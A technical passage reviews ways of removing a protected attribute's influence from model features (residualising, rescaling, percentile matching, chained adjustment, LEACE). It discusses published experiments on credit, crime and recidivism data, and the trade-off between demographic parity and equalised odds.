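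Selection rates can differ between groups even if their scores have the same average and spread. Suppose half of one group scores 1 and the other half scores −1, while in a second group 80% of people score −0.5 and 20% score 2. Both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but a cut-off at zero selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

### Trees and neural networks

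With a linear model, the analyst at least chooses the cut-off and can check its effect on each group. A decision tree has many cut-offs, which the training algorithm sets to predict the outcome. If the protected attribute helps predict the outcome, cut-offs that separate the groups reduce the tree's error.

Suppose that two equally large groups have normally distributed residuals with an average of zero and standard deviations of 5 and 15. Repayment depends only on the group, and 90% of the narrow group and 70% of the wide group repay. A linear regression gives the residual a weight of zero and predicts 80% for everyone. A tree can split the residuals at −7.9 and 7.9 and predict 84% for people between these values and 73% for everyone else. A lender that uses the tree and requires a predicted repayment rate of at least 80% would accept 88% of the narrow group and 40% of the wide group.

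Neural networks can learn similar patterns, as well as products of features. Petrulionyte and colleagues note that methods for constraining the average predictions of linear models do not extend directly to neural networks. A linear model's average prediction at each value of A is the same weighted sum of the average residuals, so one adjustment made in advance can work for any weights. A network's average prediction depends on the whole distribution of the features and changes during training.

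As shown earlier, joint independence from A protects the features against every model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same result to the features that a model computes internally. Residuals are rarely jointly independent of A, so Fairlearn recommends its CorrelationRemover mainly for linear and generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

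### The two-stage experiments of 2017

Komiyama and Shimao tested their two-stage algorithm on five real datasets. For attributes with two groups, they also equalised the groups' variances and dropped features that were constant within a group, so those results do not come from residualising alone. Both extra steps should make selection rates more equal.

The regression experiment used the Communities and Crime data on American communities. Komiyama and Shimao split the communities by their share of Black residents into a group of 970, with an average crime rate of 0.35 on a normalised scale, and a group of 1,024, with an average of 0.13. They then predicted the crime rate with linear regression and averaged the results over ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

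| Model | Gap in average prediction | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Two-stage algorithm | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Two-stage algorithm with two features left unadjusted | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The remaining gap of 0.02 is about what chance would produce in test sets of 200 communities. The code also appears to have handled the intercept correctly, even though the printed formula omits it, because without an intercept the residuals would probably have differed enough between the groups for the second regression to reproduce much of the original gap.

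The increase in error is close to the minimum needed to equalise the group averages. By the formula above, closing a gap of 0.22 between two groups of nearly equal size adds 0.22² × 0.25 = 0.012 to the mean squared error. This would raise an RMSE of 0.14 to 0.18, which matches the increase in the experiment. The larger error therefore seems to come almost entirely from equalising the averages, with little other information lost.

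For classification, Komiyama and Shimao used a ridge classifier, which applies a cut-off to a linear score. They compared the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates with the 80% threshold in American employment guidelines.

| Dataset | Attribute | Ratio, unadjusted | Ratio, two-stage | Accuracy, unadjusted | Accuracy, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
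| German credit | Age, split at 25 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Sex | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS without the strongest predictors | Sex | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Law school (bar exam) | Race | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The algorithm passed the 80% threshold every time and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. However, none of the ratios reached 1, which is consistent with the warning about cut-offs.

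When Komiyama and Shimao replaced the ridge classifier with logistic regression, the ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.72 on the Adult data but barely changed on the German data, from 0.81 to 0.80. They attribute the fall to the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities, but the curve can't be the direct cause because it never changes which of two people scores higher. Requiring a probability above 50% is the same as requiring log-odds above zero, so logistic regression, like the ridge classifier, applies a cut-off to a linear score. The two methods must have differed in their weights or in how many people they selected.

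They also tried naive Bayes, support vector machines and gradient boosting. They report significantly lower ratios than with logistic regression but give no figures. This is early evidence that non-linear models undo some of the adjustment, even when the residuals have equal variances.

### Leaving some features unadjusted

The third row of the Communities and Crime table involves explanatory attributes, which the analyst leaves unadjusted because differences in them seem to justify different predictions. For example, Komiyama and Shimao note that women in the Adult data work fewer hours per week than men on average, so a model that equalised predicted incomes would imply lower hourly pay for men.

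In the crime data, leaving two of about a hundred features unadjusted brought back more than half of the original gap, while the RMSE fell from 0.18 to 0.15. The two features were the percentage of women who are divorced and the percentage of immigrants who had arrived in the past three years. The choice of which features to leave unadjusted, as explanatory attributes, can therefore matter as much as the choice to residualise.

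An unadjusted feature can also bring back more of the gap than the analyst intended, because it can still act as a proxy for A. In the four-person example, suppose the analyst regards X as a fair basis for different predictions. The coefficient of X in the full regression is 0.2 and the groups differ by 10 on X, so X justifies a gap of 2. But a regression on X alone gives X a coefficient of 0.22 and produces a gap of 2.2. The extra 0.2 comes from the direct effect of A.

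The analyst can avoid this by including A when fitting the second regression and then giving everyone the same value of A when making predictions. The coefficient of X is then 0.2 and the gap is 2. With several features, including A also prevents the change in the residuals' coefficients that can occur when the regression contains an unadjusted feature but not A.

### Five models on the same residuals

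*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* compares five models trained on plain residuals, without equalising variances. The last column gives the accuracy, mentioned earlier, of guessing the protected attribute from each model's predictions on the Adult data. Always guessing the larger group would be right 67% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, German credit | Accuracy, Adult | Attribute guessed from predictions, Adult |
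|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% | 84% | 67% |
| AdaBoost | 75% | 84% | 67% |
| Neural network | 75% | 85% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | 75% | 85% | 73% |
| Random forest | 75% | 85% | 72% |

The predictions of the support vector machine and the random forest clearly contained information about the attribute. The neural network's predictions did not by this measure, but the measure is insensitive when one group is much larger. The paper also reports that AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers (often small decision trees), came closer to perfect fairness than logistic regression on the Adult data, so a more flexible model isn't always less fair. Logistic regression was at most one percentage point less accurate than any other model, so there is little reason to accept the extra risk of a non-linear model on these datasets.

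Residualising changed the typical feature only slightly. The residuals had an average correlation of 0.993 or 0.994 with the original features, which implies that a typical feature's correlation with the attribute was about 0.1. Any large gap in the original predictions must therefore have come from many weak proxies or a few unusually strong ones.

A simulation in the same paper shows that a gap between groups can remain when a cut-off is applied to a linear score built from residuals. It has two normally distributed features and two groups, red and blue. When a logistic regression used the original features, blue people made up 76.2% of those assigned to one outcome and 36.5% of those assigned to the other. With residuals, the shares were 62.7% and 52.9%. The difference fell from about 40 percentage points to about 10, and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.1%.

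### Recent tests with tree and neural models

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025), which tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. Given labelled rows from a new table as examples, TabPFN predicts the labels of other rows without further training.

Kenfack and colleagues applied Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, with full removal, to eight datasets. They fitted the adjustment on the example rows, applied it to those rows and the test rows, and repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times. The table gives the difference in selection rates between groups, in percentage points, and TabPFN's accuracy in predicting the protected attribute from the original features. The five datasets whose names begin with ACS come from a US census survey.

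| Dataset | Attribute | Selection gap, original features | Selection gap, residuals | Attribute guessed from original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Sex | 14.2 | 26.8 | 77% |
| ACSEmployment | Sex | 1.1 | 3.9 | 64% |
| ACSMobility | Sex | 2.3 | 6.3 | 68% |
| German credit | Age | 5.1 | 11.8 | 73% |
| ACSTravelTime | Sex | 9.8 | 9.8 | 76% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Sex | 1.8 | 1.6 | 91% |
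| Diabetes | Race | 1.7 | 1.3 | 80% |
| CelebA | Sex | 14.5 | 13.2 | 85% |

TabPFN predicted the attribute from the residualised features with 100% accuracy on all eight datasets. The selection gap grew substantially on four of them and changed little on the others. On ACSIncome, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, the gap among people who do earn that much also widened, from 5.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

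Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the model detects the adjustment itself. Most of the features are categories or whole numbers, so subtracting a different amount in each group gives the groups different sets of possible values, as in the earlier example of home ownership. The model could therefore recover the attribute and, with it, all the information in the original features. Its accuracy on ACSIncome rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

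They propose adjusting the example rows but not the test rows. The accuracy of guessing sex on ACSIncome then fell to 54%, and selection rates became more equal than with no adjustment. Accuracy fell because the pattern the model learned from the adjusted examples does not occur in the test rows. The test rows still contain information about sex, because they keep the original features, from which TabPFN could guess sex correctly 77% of the time.

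Training a linear regression on residualised features and then applying it to the original values is a bad idea. In the four-person example, the regression learns a weight of 0.2 from the residuals. The original values differ by 10 on average between the groups, so the average predictions differ by 2. That gap is barely smaller than the 2.2 from dropping A, while using residuals for both training and prediction reduces it to zero.

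Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, tested the CorrelationRemover on three education datasets with logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forests and boosted trees. The fairness methods they tried had inconsistent effects. On one synthetic version of a dataset of Portuguese mathematics students, the CorrelationRemover lowered their overall fairness score by 3.8%. The study gives little evidence about which models suit residuals, because the main results pool all four. The score combines three measures of differences in errors and omits selection rates. Liu and colleagues also describe adjusting only the training data, which would remove the guarantee even for the linear models.

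### Penalising the attribute's coefficient instead

An analyst who is willing to accept some gap in exchange for accuracy can keep A in the second regression and limit its influence. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* proposes this as an alternative to partial removal. With one feature and one attribute, the method chooses c, β and γ to minimise

Σ(Yᵢ − c − βRᵢ − γAᵢ)² + λγ².

The last term is a ridge penalty on γ. If λ is zero, the model makes the same predictions as an ordinary regression on X and A. As λ grows, γ shrinks towards zero and the model approaches the regression on residuals alone. Because R and A are uncorrelated, β is the same for every λ. In the four-person example, β is 0.2 and the gap between the groups is γ = 3/(1 + λ).

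The analyst sets λ indirectly, by choosing a limit r on the share of the predictions' variance that comes from A. The method then finds the smallest penalty that keeps the share within that limit. In the example, the share without any penalty is 36%. A limit of 10% leaves a gap of 1.33, and a limit of 1% leaves a gap of 0.40. These gaps are larger than one might expect from the percentages, because variance depends on the square of the gap, so the gap is worth reporting alongside r.

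At r = 0 the model is a plain regression on the residuals, so its predictions are uncorrelated with A. They are independent of A only if the weighted sum of the residuals is, so the paper's description of r = 0 as full statistical parity is too strong.

The researchers compared their method with several others on six datasets. Zafar and colleagues' method keeps the original features and restricts the weights so that the predictions have little covariance with A. Under the strictest limit, it lost far more accuracy than theirs. The four-person example shows why this can happen. With X as the only input, the only weight that makes the predictions uncorrelated with A is zero, so everyone gets a prediction of 16.5 and the RMSE is 2.5. The regression on residuals uses each person's A to compute their residual, so it can still distinguish between people within each group, and its RMSE is 1.5.

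The ridge penalty should be applied only to the second regression. The paper points out that the published experiments for an earlier method, from 2018, also used ridge regression to compute the residuals, which left the residuals correlated with the protected attributes. In the four-person example, a penalty of 1 on the first regression would halve its slope from 10 to 5 and leave a gap of 5 between the groups' average residuals.

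## Stronger adjustments when residuals are not enough

If tests show that the residuals still depend on A, the analyst can choose a further adjustment to suit the form of the dependence. A more flexible regression can remove a curved trend, and rescaling can correct unequal spread. If the groups' distributions differ in shape, the analyst can replace values with their ranks within each group. If only combinations of features predict A, the analyst can adjust the features in sequence. Adjustments that remove more dependence require the analyst to estimate more from the same data.

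### Curved relations

If a feature follows a curve in A, the remedy is to subtract the curve instead of a straight line. The analyst replaces b₀ + b₁A with the average of the feature at each value of A:

R = X − m(A), where m(a) = E[X | A = a].

If m is exact, R averages zero at every value of A, which makes it mean-independent of A.

In the earlier example with average credit histories of 4, 15 and 20 years at ages 30, 50 and 70, adding a column for (age − 50)² to the regression gives

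predicted history = 15 + 0.4 × (age − 50) − 0.0075 × (age − 50)².

This curve passes through all three averages, so the average residual is zero at every age. With more than three ages, one squared term may not be enough, and the analyst can then use age bands, a spline (a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces) or a random forest. None of this helps with a categorical attribute, because a regression with an indicator column for all but one category already predicts every category's average.

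A very flexible regression can fit individual data points instead of the trend. If everyone in the training data has a different age and the curve passes through every point, all the residuals are zero and the downstream model has nothing to learn from. To avoid this, the analyst can split the training data into, say, five parts and compute each part's residuals from a curve fitted to the other four.

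Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2021), in *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, extend this adjustment to kernel methods, which in effect fit a linear model to many functions of the features, such as squares and products. Their method subtracts from each function its average among people with the same value of A. Every prediction linear in the adjusted functions then has the same average at every value of A. They acknowledge that this is weaker than full independence.

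A nonlinear model can sometimes recover A exactly from the adjusted functions. The earlier residuals, for example, average zero in both groups and have standard deviations of 5 and 15. If the model uses R and R², the adjustment leaves R unchanged and subtracts the group average from R², which is 25 in the narrow group and 225 in the wide group. Any weighted sum of the two adjusted columns then averages zero in both groups. But a neural network could square the first column and subtract the second to get 25 or 225, which identifies the group. The adjusted columns are therefore suitable only for models that are linear in them.

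### Unequal spread

When residuals are more spread out in one group, the analyst can divide each residual by its group's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 5 and 15, a residual of 10 becomes 2 in the narrow group and 0.67 in the wide group. If the residuals are normally distributed in both groups, the rescaled residuals are standard normal in each and therefore independent of A. For example, a cut-off of 1 selects 16% of each group.

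Normality isn't essential. What matters is that the feature has the form

X = m(A) + s(A) × η,

where s(A) is the spread at each value of A and the noise η is independent of A. This is broader than the condition for plain residuals, which requires m to be a straight line and s to be constant. For a numerical attribute, the analyst can estimate s(A) by regressing the squared residuals on a flexible function of A and taking the square root of the prediction. In the credit history example, this would allow for the narrower range of histories among young applicants.

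Rescaling features one at a time doesn't change the correlations between them. In the earlier example, both residuals are already standard normal in each group, but their correlation is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. Rescaling therefore has no effect, and the rule that accepts everyone whose residuals sum to more than 2 still accepts 12% of the first group and 2% of the second.

For a linear model, the analyst can solve this problem by rescaling the prediction instead of the features. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, start with an ordinary linear regression that includes A. They then compute

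fair prediction = μ̄ + σ̄ × (prediction − μ_g)/σ_g,

where μ_g and σ_g are the average and standard deviation of the predictions in the person's group, and μ̄ and σ̄ are the averages of these across groups, weighted by group size. In the example with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, the sum of the residuals has a standard deviation of 1.73 in one group and 1 in the other. With equally large groups, both become 1.37, and the rule accepts 7% of each.

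If the features are jointly Gaussian within each group and the outcome is a linear function of the features and A plus normal noise, no predictor that satisfies demographic parity has a lower mean squared error. Tierny and colleagues also show that, for a linear model with such features, unfairness equals the variance of the groups' average predictions plus the variance of the standard deviations of predictions within each group. Residualising removes only the first term.

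Tests of the method used crime rates in American communities, law school grades and a vital sign of intensive-care patients. The table gives the largest difference between two groups in the share of people below any single cut-off. The middle column of results comes from a method that includes A in the regression and then in effect gives everyone the same value of A.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Ordinary regression | Same A for everyone | Rescaled predictions |
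|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Share of Black residents | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Law school | Race | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Intensive care | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On the crime data, the RMSE rose from 0.15 to 0.19, about as much as with Komiyama and Shimao's two-stage algorithm. It hardly changed on the other two datasets. The remaining gaps probably come from sampling error and predictions that aren't normally distributed.

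### Differences in shape

Lum and Johndrow proposed a method that removes any difference in shape from a continuous feature, such as a long tail of high values in one group. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the whole distribution of the feature at each value of A.
2. Find each person's percentile among people with the same value of A, written u = F(x | a).
3. Replace the person's value with the value at that percentile of a common target distribution.

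Among people with the same value of A, a tenth are in the bottom tenth of that group, a fifth are in the bottom fifth, and so on. The percentile u therefore has the same uniform distribution at every value of A, so it is independent of A. The new value of the feature is computed from u alone, so it is independent of A too.

The jointly Gaussian version of the credit history example shows how this relates to residualising. There, a residual of +4 puts a person at the 84th percentile for their age, whatever that age is. The 84th percentile of the whole population is 20 years of history, so everyone with that residual gets a new value of 20. In general, with a population mean of 15, a population standard deviation of 5 and a residual standard deviation of 4,

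new value = 15 + 5 × (R/4) = 15 + 1.25R.

If the feature is a linear function of A plus normal noise with constant spread, and the target distribution is normal, the method gives the residuals on a different scale. A linear regression makes the same predictions from either version of the feature. Apart from scale, the two methods give different results only when the feature's relation to A is curved or the spread or shape of the noise varies with A.

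Lum and Johndrow suggest using the feature's overall distribution as the target, so that adjusted ages still look like ages. The choice of target doesn't affect decision trees, because they use only the order of the values. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, connect the method to optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible. For a single continuous feature, matching percentiles changes the data no more than the chosen target requires. Tierny and colleagues' formula does the same for normally distributed predictions, using a normal target with mean μ̄ and standard deviation σ̄.

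### Counts and yes-or-no features

Percentiles are ambiguous when many people have the same value. In the earlier home ownership example, 70% of one group and 50% of another own their homes. Non-owners in the first group share the percentiles from 0 to 30, and owners share those from 30 to 100. In the second group, the ranges are 0 to 50 and 50 to 100. Lum and Johndrow solve this by drawing each person's percentile at random from the range that their value covers.

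If the groups are equally large, 60% of the population own their homes, so the adjusted feature records a person as an owner if the drawn percentile is above 40. One owner in seven in the first group is then recorded as a non-owner, and one non-owner in five in the second group is recorded as an owner. Nobody else's record changes. The adjusted share of owners is 60% in both groups, so the adjusted feature is independent of A, whereas a person's regression residual was always enough to determine their group.

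The draws also mean that two people with identical records can get different predictions. Johndrow and Lum therefore create 50 adjusted datasets and average each person's predictions over them. Predictions from a single draw are independent of A. Averaging makes them more stable but guarantees only that they have the same average in every group. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of repayment for owners and 70% for non-owners. Averaged over many draws, the predictions are 87% for owners and 70% for non-owners in the first group, and 90% and 74% in the second. Both groups average 82%, but a lender that requires 88% would accept nobody from the first group and half of the second.

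### Features that reveal A in combination

To make the features jointly independent of A, Lum and Johndrow adjust them in a chain. They adjust the first feature for A, the second for A and the adjusted first feature, the third for A and the two adjusted features before it, and so on. Each new feature is then independent of A and of all the adjusted features before it, so the joint distribution is a product:

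P(new features | A) = P(new X₁) × P(new X₂) × … × P(new Xₖ).

No factor on the right-hand side depends on A, so no model can recover A from the features, however it combines them.

In the example with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, the chain leaves R₁ alone and replaces R₂ with

(R₂ − 0.5R₁)/0.87 in the first group and (R₂ + 0.5R₁)/0.87 in the second.

In each group, the two features are now standard normal and independent of each other. A rule that accepts everyone whose two features sum to more than 2 accepts 8% of each group.

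A chain can destroy useful information. In the earlier example with two coins, R₂ = A × R₁, so A and R₁ determine R₂. Adjusting R₂ for both leaves only the random draw, so the new R₂ is noise. If the analyst starts with R₂ instead, R₁ becomes noise. The order can therefore determine which information survives, although Lum and Johndrow are right to call it arbitrary as far as independence is concerned. If some features are much better predictors than others, it makes sense to put them first.

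Johndrow and Lum illustrate the chain with a simulation of 10,000 people in two groups. One feature is normally distributed, and the other is a count. A one-unit rise in the normal feature multiplies the expected count by 1.1 in one group and by 1.8 in the other. They then predicted an outcome with linear regression. One group still had a much longer tail of high predictions when they adjusted the features separately, but the two groups' predictions had nearly identical distributions when they used the chain.

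The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of the chain. The separate adjustment assumed that the count had a Poisson distribution within each group, which would make its variance equal to its mean. In the group with the stronger relation, the mean is about 10 and the variance about 58, so the assumption was badly wrong. The separately adjusted count was therefore probably not independent of the group even on its own. Some of the long tail may have come from the incorrect Poisson assumption.

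### The Broward County test

In 2016, Lum and Johndrow applied the chain to the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges used the COMPAS risk score. They wanted to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years of release, with race as the protected attribute. The six features were age, sex, the number of earlier offences, and three counts of juvenile offences. They used linear regression for the logarithm of age, logistic regression for sex, and models designed for data with many zeros for the counts.

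They then trained random forests on the original features without race and on the adjusted features. With the original features, far more Black defendants received predicted probabilities above 50%. With the adjusted features, the distributions of predictions were nearly identical by race. The AUC was 0.71 before the adjustment and 0.72 after it, though Johndrow and Lum's longer 2017 paper reverses these figures. Either way, the adjustment barely changed accuracy, and both AUCs were close to the 0.70 that the makers of COMPAS had reported for their own score.

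The 2017 paper also breaks the errors down by race, using a cut-off of 50%. Among people who were not arrested again, the original model wrongly predicted a new arrest for 24% of African-American, 13% of Caucasian and 12% of Hispanic defendants. After the adjustment, the figures were 18%, 22% and 19%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from 12 to 4 percentage points, but Caucasian defendants now had the highest rate and African-American defendants the lowest.

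Most of the checks on the adjusted features compared race with one feature at a time. The relation between race and each feature fell to almost nothing, but these checks would miss a relation that appears only when features are combined, as in the example of the two coins. The similar distributions of predictions are better evidence because the random forest could have used combinations of features, but they cover only the combinations that help to predict a new arrest.

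### The cost of estimating whole distributions

Ranking requires estimating each group's whole distribution, not just the average that residualising uses. In a group of 50 people, the estimated percentile of someone at the 90th percentile is typically off by about 4 points, and it is hardly possible to distinguish the top 1% from the top 2%. A chain is more demanding still, because it requires the distribution of each feature at every combination of A and the earlier features. *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (Bower, Niss and colleagues, 2018) objects that such distributions are hard to estimate in general, especially with many features.

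Johndrow and Lum use regression models, so that estimates for small groups also draw on data from large ones. The models can also adjust for a numerical attribute such as age, even though few people share exactly the same value. However, the adjusted features are independent of A only if the models are right. They advise against automating the process and check the fit of every model separately.

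That takes a lot of work if there are many features. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop the chain, call it burdensome even for 64 features in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018). They instead compress the features into a smaller number of components, residualise these, and rebuild the features from the residualised components. The compression makes the method practical for datasets with more features than people, such as brain scans.

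The rebuilt features are uncorrelated with A but not necessarily independent of it. To cover some non-linear relations, Aliverti and colleagues add products of features as extra columns before the adjustment. On the Broward County data, this gave 64 columns. The AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.708 for logistic regression and from 0.712 to 0.642 for a random forest. Lum and Johndrow's random forest lost almost no predictive performance on data from the same county, so removing racial differences doesn't by itself explain the drop for Aliverti and colleagues' forest. The compression may have obscured details that their forest used.

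Bower and colleagues also propose a regression that compares only people who ought to be treated alike. In their recidivism example, they estimate racial differences in the features among people who were not arrested again, and among people later charged with offences of the same degree, then subtract these differences from everyone's features. This needs far less data than a chain, but it targets a different condition from demographic parity and can overcorrect. With a cut-off at the median score, the share of people wrongly flagged changed from 40% to 27% for African-American defendants and from 22% to 42% for Caucasian defendants.

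### When A is unavailable at the time of use

The feature adjustments described so far require A for every new person, but many organisations may not record it or be allowed to use it. Linear concept erasure requires A only in the training data. Researchers developed it mainly for embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text or images, but it works on any set of numerical features.

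The best-known version is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). For a single protected attribute, their matrix formula amounts to three steps:

1. Regress A on all the features together, which gives a prediction Â for each person.
2. Regress each feature on Â.
3. Subtract the part of the feature that varies with Â, keeping the feature's average.

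In symbols, with b as the slope from step 2,

new X = X − b × (Â − mean(A)).

LEACE therefore residualises the features on a prediction of A, which the user can compute from the features alone. The result is uncorrelated with the true A as well as with Â. This is because the prediction errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every feature, so Cov(X, A) = Cov(X, Â) and Cov(Â, A) = Var(Â). It follows that

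Cov(new X, A) = Cov(X, Â) − b × Var(Â) = 0.

An estimate of A from another source doesn't generally have this property, as the earlier example with noisy ages showed.

Residualising keeps all the differences between people within a group. Because LEACE adjusts each person's features without using their value of A, it removes one whole direction from the data, including the differences within groups along it. With a single feature, that direction is the feature itself, so in the four-person example the values 40, 60, 50 and 70 all become 55. Losing one direction usually matters much less in a typical embedding, which has 768 numbers.

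For a categorical attribute, *LEACE* proves that the features have zero covariance with A exactly when no linear classifier can predict A better than a constant guess. The result applies to convex losses, such as logistic loss, so it doesn't cover predictions made by applying a cut-off to a linear score.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of short biographies, which were labelled with gender and profession. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the altered embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the difference to 0.158. Retraining thus brought back most of the bias that LEACE had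 removed, even though the embeddings contained no linear information about gender.

Non-linear models can recover far more of an erased attribute than linear models can. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four vision models, using 85 pairs of a protected attribute and a prediction task. On new photographs, linear models predicted the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, only slightly better than guessing, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

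### Other ways to erase an attribute

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares several later methods, which change what the erasure preserves or where it applies. SPLINCE removes the features' covariance with A, as LEACE does, but also keeps their covariance with the outcome unchanged. This extra condition often makes little practical difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that, for a two-group attribute, a linear model retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either method. RLACE, which is older than LEACE, trains a linear model to predict A and, against it, a linear transformation to prevent that prediction.

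*Erasing the Wrong Thing* introduces a variant that removes differences only among people with the same outcome. Its main test is detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear detector from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant lowered it only to 0.865. The variant deliberately keeps the link between tubes and collapsed lungs, so it is unsuitable for demographic parity.

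Ordinary residualising can make an attribute easier to detect among people with the same outcome. In the same experiment, it raised the AUC for detecting a tube by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the original embeddings, for a neural network that was also given the diagnosis. For example, suppose a feature is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, so that it reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its average is 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without. After subtracting these averages, patients with a collapsed lung have a residual of 0.12 if they have a tube and 0.89 if they don't, so the residual now reveals which of them have one.

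A more ambitious goal is to build new features that are fully independent of A. The methods that Janssen and colleagues list use neural networks, kernels and convex optimisation, among other techniques. A common approach trains one network to produce the features and another to predict A from them, and rewards the first when the second fails. This can remove non-linear dependence, but, as with the prediction test, a different or larger network may still predict A. Kernel-based erasure has a similar problem. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier attempts to remove information for one kernel did not work well for others. They conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear model without damaging the data, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

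### From test result to remedy

The table matches each result with the simplest remedy likely to help.

| What the tests find | Remedy | What it achieves if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| The average residual varies with age or another numerical attribute | Regress on a flexible function of A | The same average at every value of A |
| The averages match but the spread differs | Divide by the standard deviation at each value of A | Independence for each feature, if the shapes match |
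| A linear model's predictions differ in spread | Rescale the predictions within each group | Independent predictions, if their shapes match |
| The shapes differ | Match percentiles to a common distribution | Independence for each continuous feature |
| The feature has few possible values, or its decimals reveal the group | Match percentiles with random draws | Independence for each feature, within a single draw |
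| Each feature passes alone, but together they predict A | Adjust the features in a chain | Joint independence, within a single draw |
| A is unknown for new people | Use LEACE | The same average for every linear score |

A sensible approach is to start with the simplest remedy that fits and repeat the tests on new people. If sampling error in the original regression caused the failure, more data from the smallest group would help more than a more complex method, which would have to estimate more from the same few people. With very small groups, the best option may be to keep the plain residuals and use a linear model.

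## What the method does not settle about fairness

Even if the adjusted features are jointly independent of A, so that every model built on them satisfies demographic parity, people can still reasonably object to the decisions. They may care more about errors than about selection rates, or they may distrust the outcomes in the training data. They may also object to the method itself, because a lender has to know an applicant's sex, race or age to compute a residual.

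### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups and can make 100 loans. In group 1, 60 applicants are qualified, and in group 0, 40 are. The lender ranks the applicants perfectly within each group. Demographic parity requires 50 loans to each group, so the lender approves 50 of the 60 qualified people in group 1 (83%). In group 0 it approves all 40 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones. Ten qualified people in group 1 get no loan, although the lender knows they are better risks than the ten unqualified people it approved.

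These decisions violate another fairness criterion, equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. It requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, the lender must approve the same share of qualified people in every group, and the same share of unqualified people. A perfect predictor, which approves exactly the qualified people, satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity whenever the share of qualified people differs between groups.

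Better data cannot resolve the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members that the lender approves, and f the share of its unqualified members that the lender approves. The group's selection rate is

t·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (t − f)·q.

Under equalised odds, the approval rate for qualified applicants, t, is the same in both groups, and so is the approval rate for unqualified applicants, f. If the share of applicants who are qualified, q, differs between the groups, their overall approval rates can be equal only if t = f. The lender would then approve qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate.

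In this example, the lender could equalise t alone and keep demographic parity, but it would then approve about 33 qualified and 17 unqualified people in group 0. Seven qualified people in that group would lose their loans to unqualified ones, and nobody in group 1 would benefit.

Baer and colleagues quote a further objection from Hardt and colleagues, that demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified people in one group and random people in another. Residualising can have this effect by accident. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a residual identifies the qualified people perfectly in a large group but is unrelated to qualification in a small one. A lender that approves everyone with a positive residual might select half of each group, and everyone it approves in the large group would be qualified, but only half of those in the small group would be. Independence between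 R and A does not rule this out, because it places no condition on how R relates to Y within each group. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem.

The best argument for demographic parity is that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* recommends demographic parity when there are no reliable outcome data. A perfect predictor of the recorded outcomes always satisfies equalised odds, so if the records are biased, equalised odds will carry that bias into future decisions. The paper therefore follows Wachter and colleagues in calling equalised odds "bias-preserving" and demographic parity "bias-transforming".

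Baer and colleagues also call equalised odds misleading. They say the appeal to perfect predictors is much weaker when outcomes are numerical. Equalised odds also conflicts with calibration by group, which requires, for example, that among people with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% in every group have the outcome. Two proofs from 2017 show that no predictor can satisfy both when outcome rates differ between groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Violating equalised odds is therefore not decisive evidence that a predictor is unfair. But someone who trusts the outcome data has good reason to prefer equalised odds to demographic parity.

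### Differences that may be legitimate

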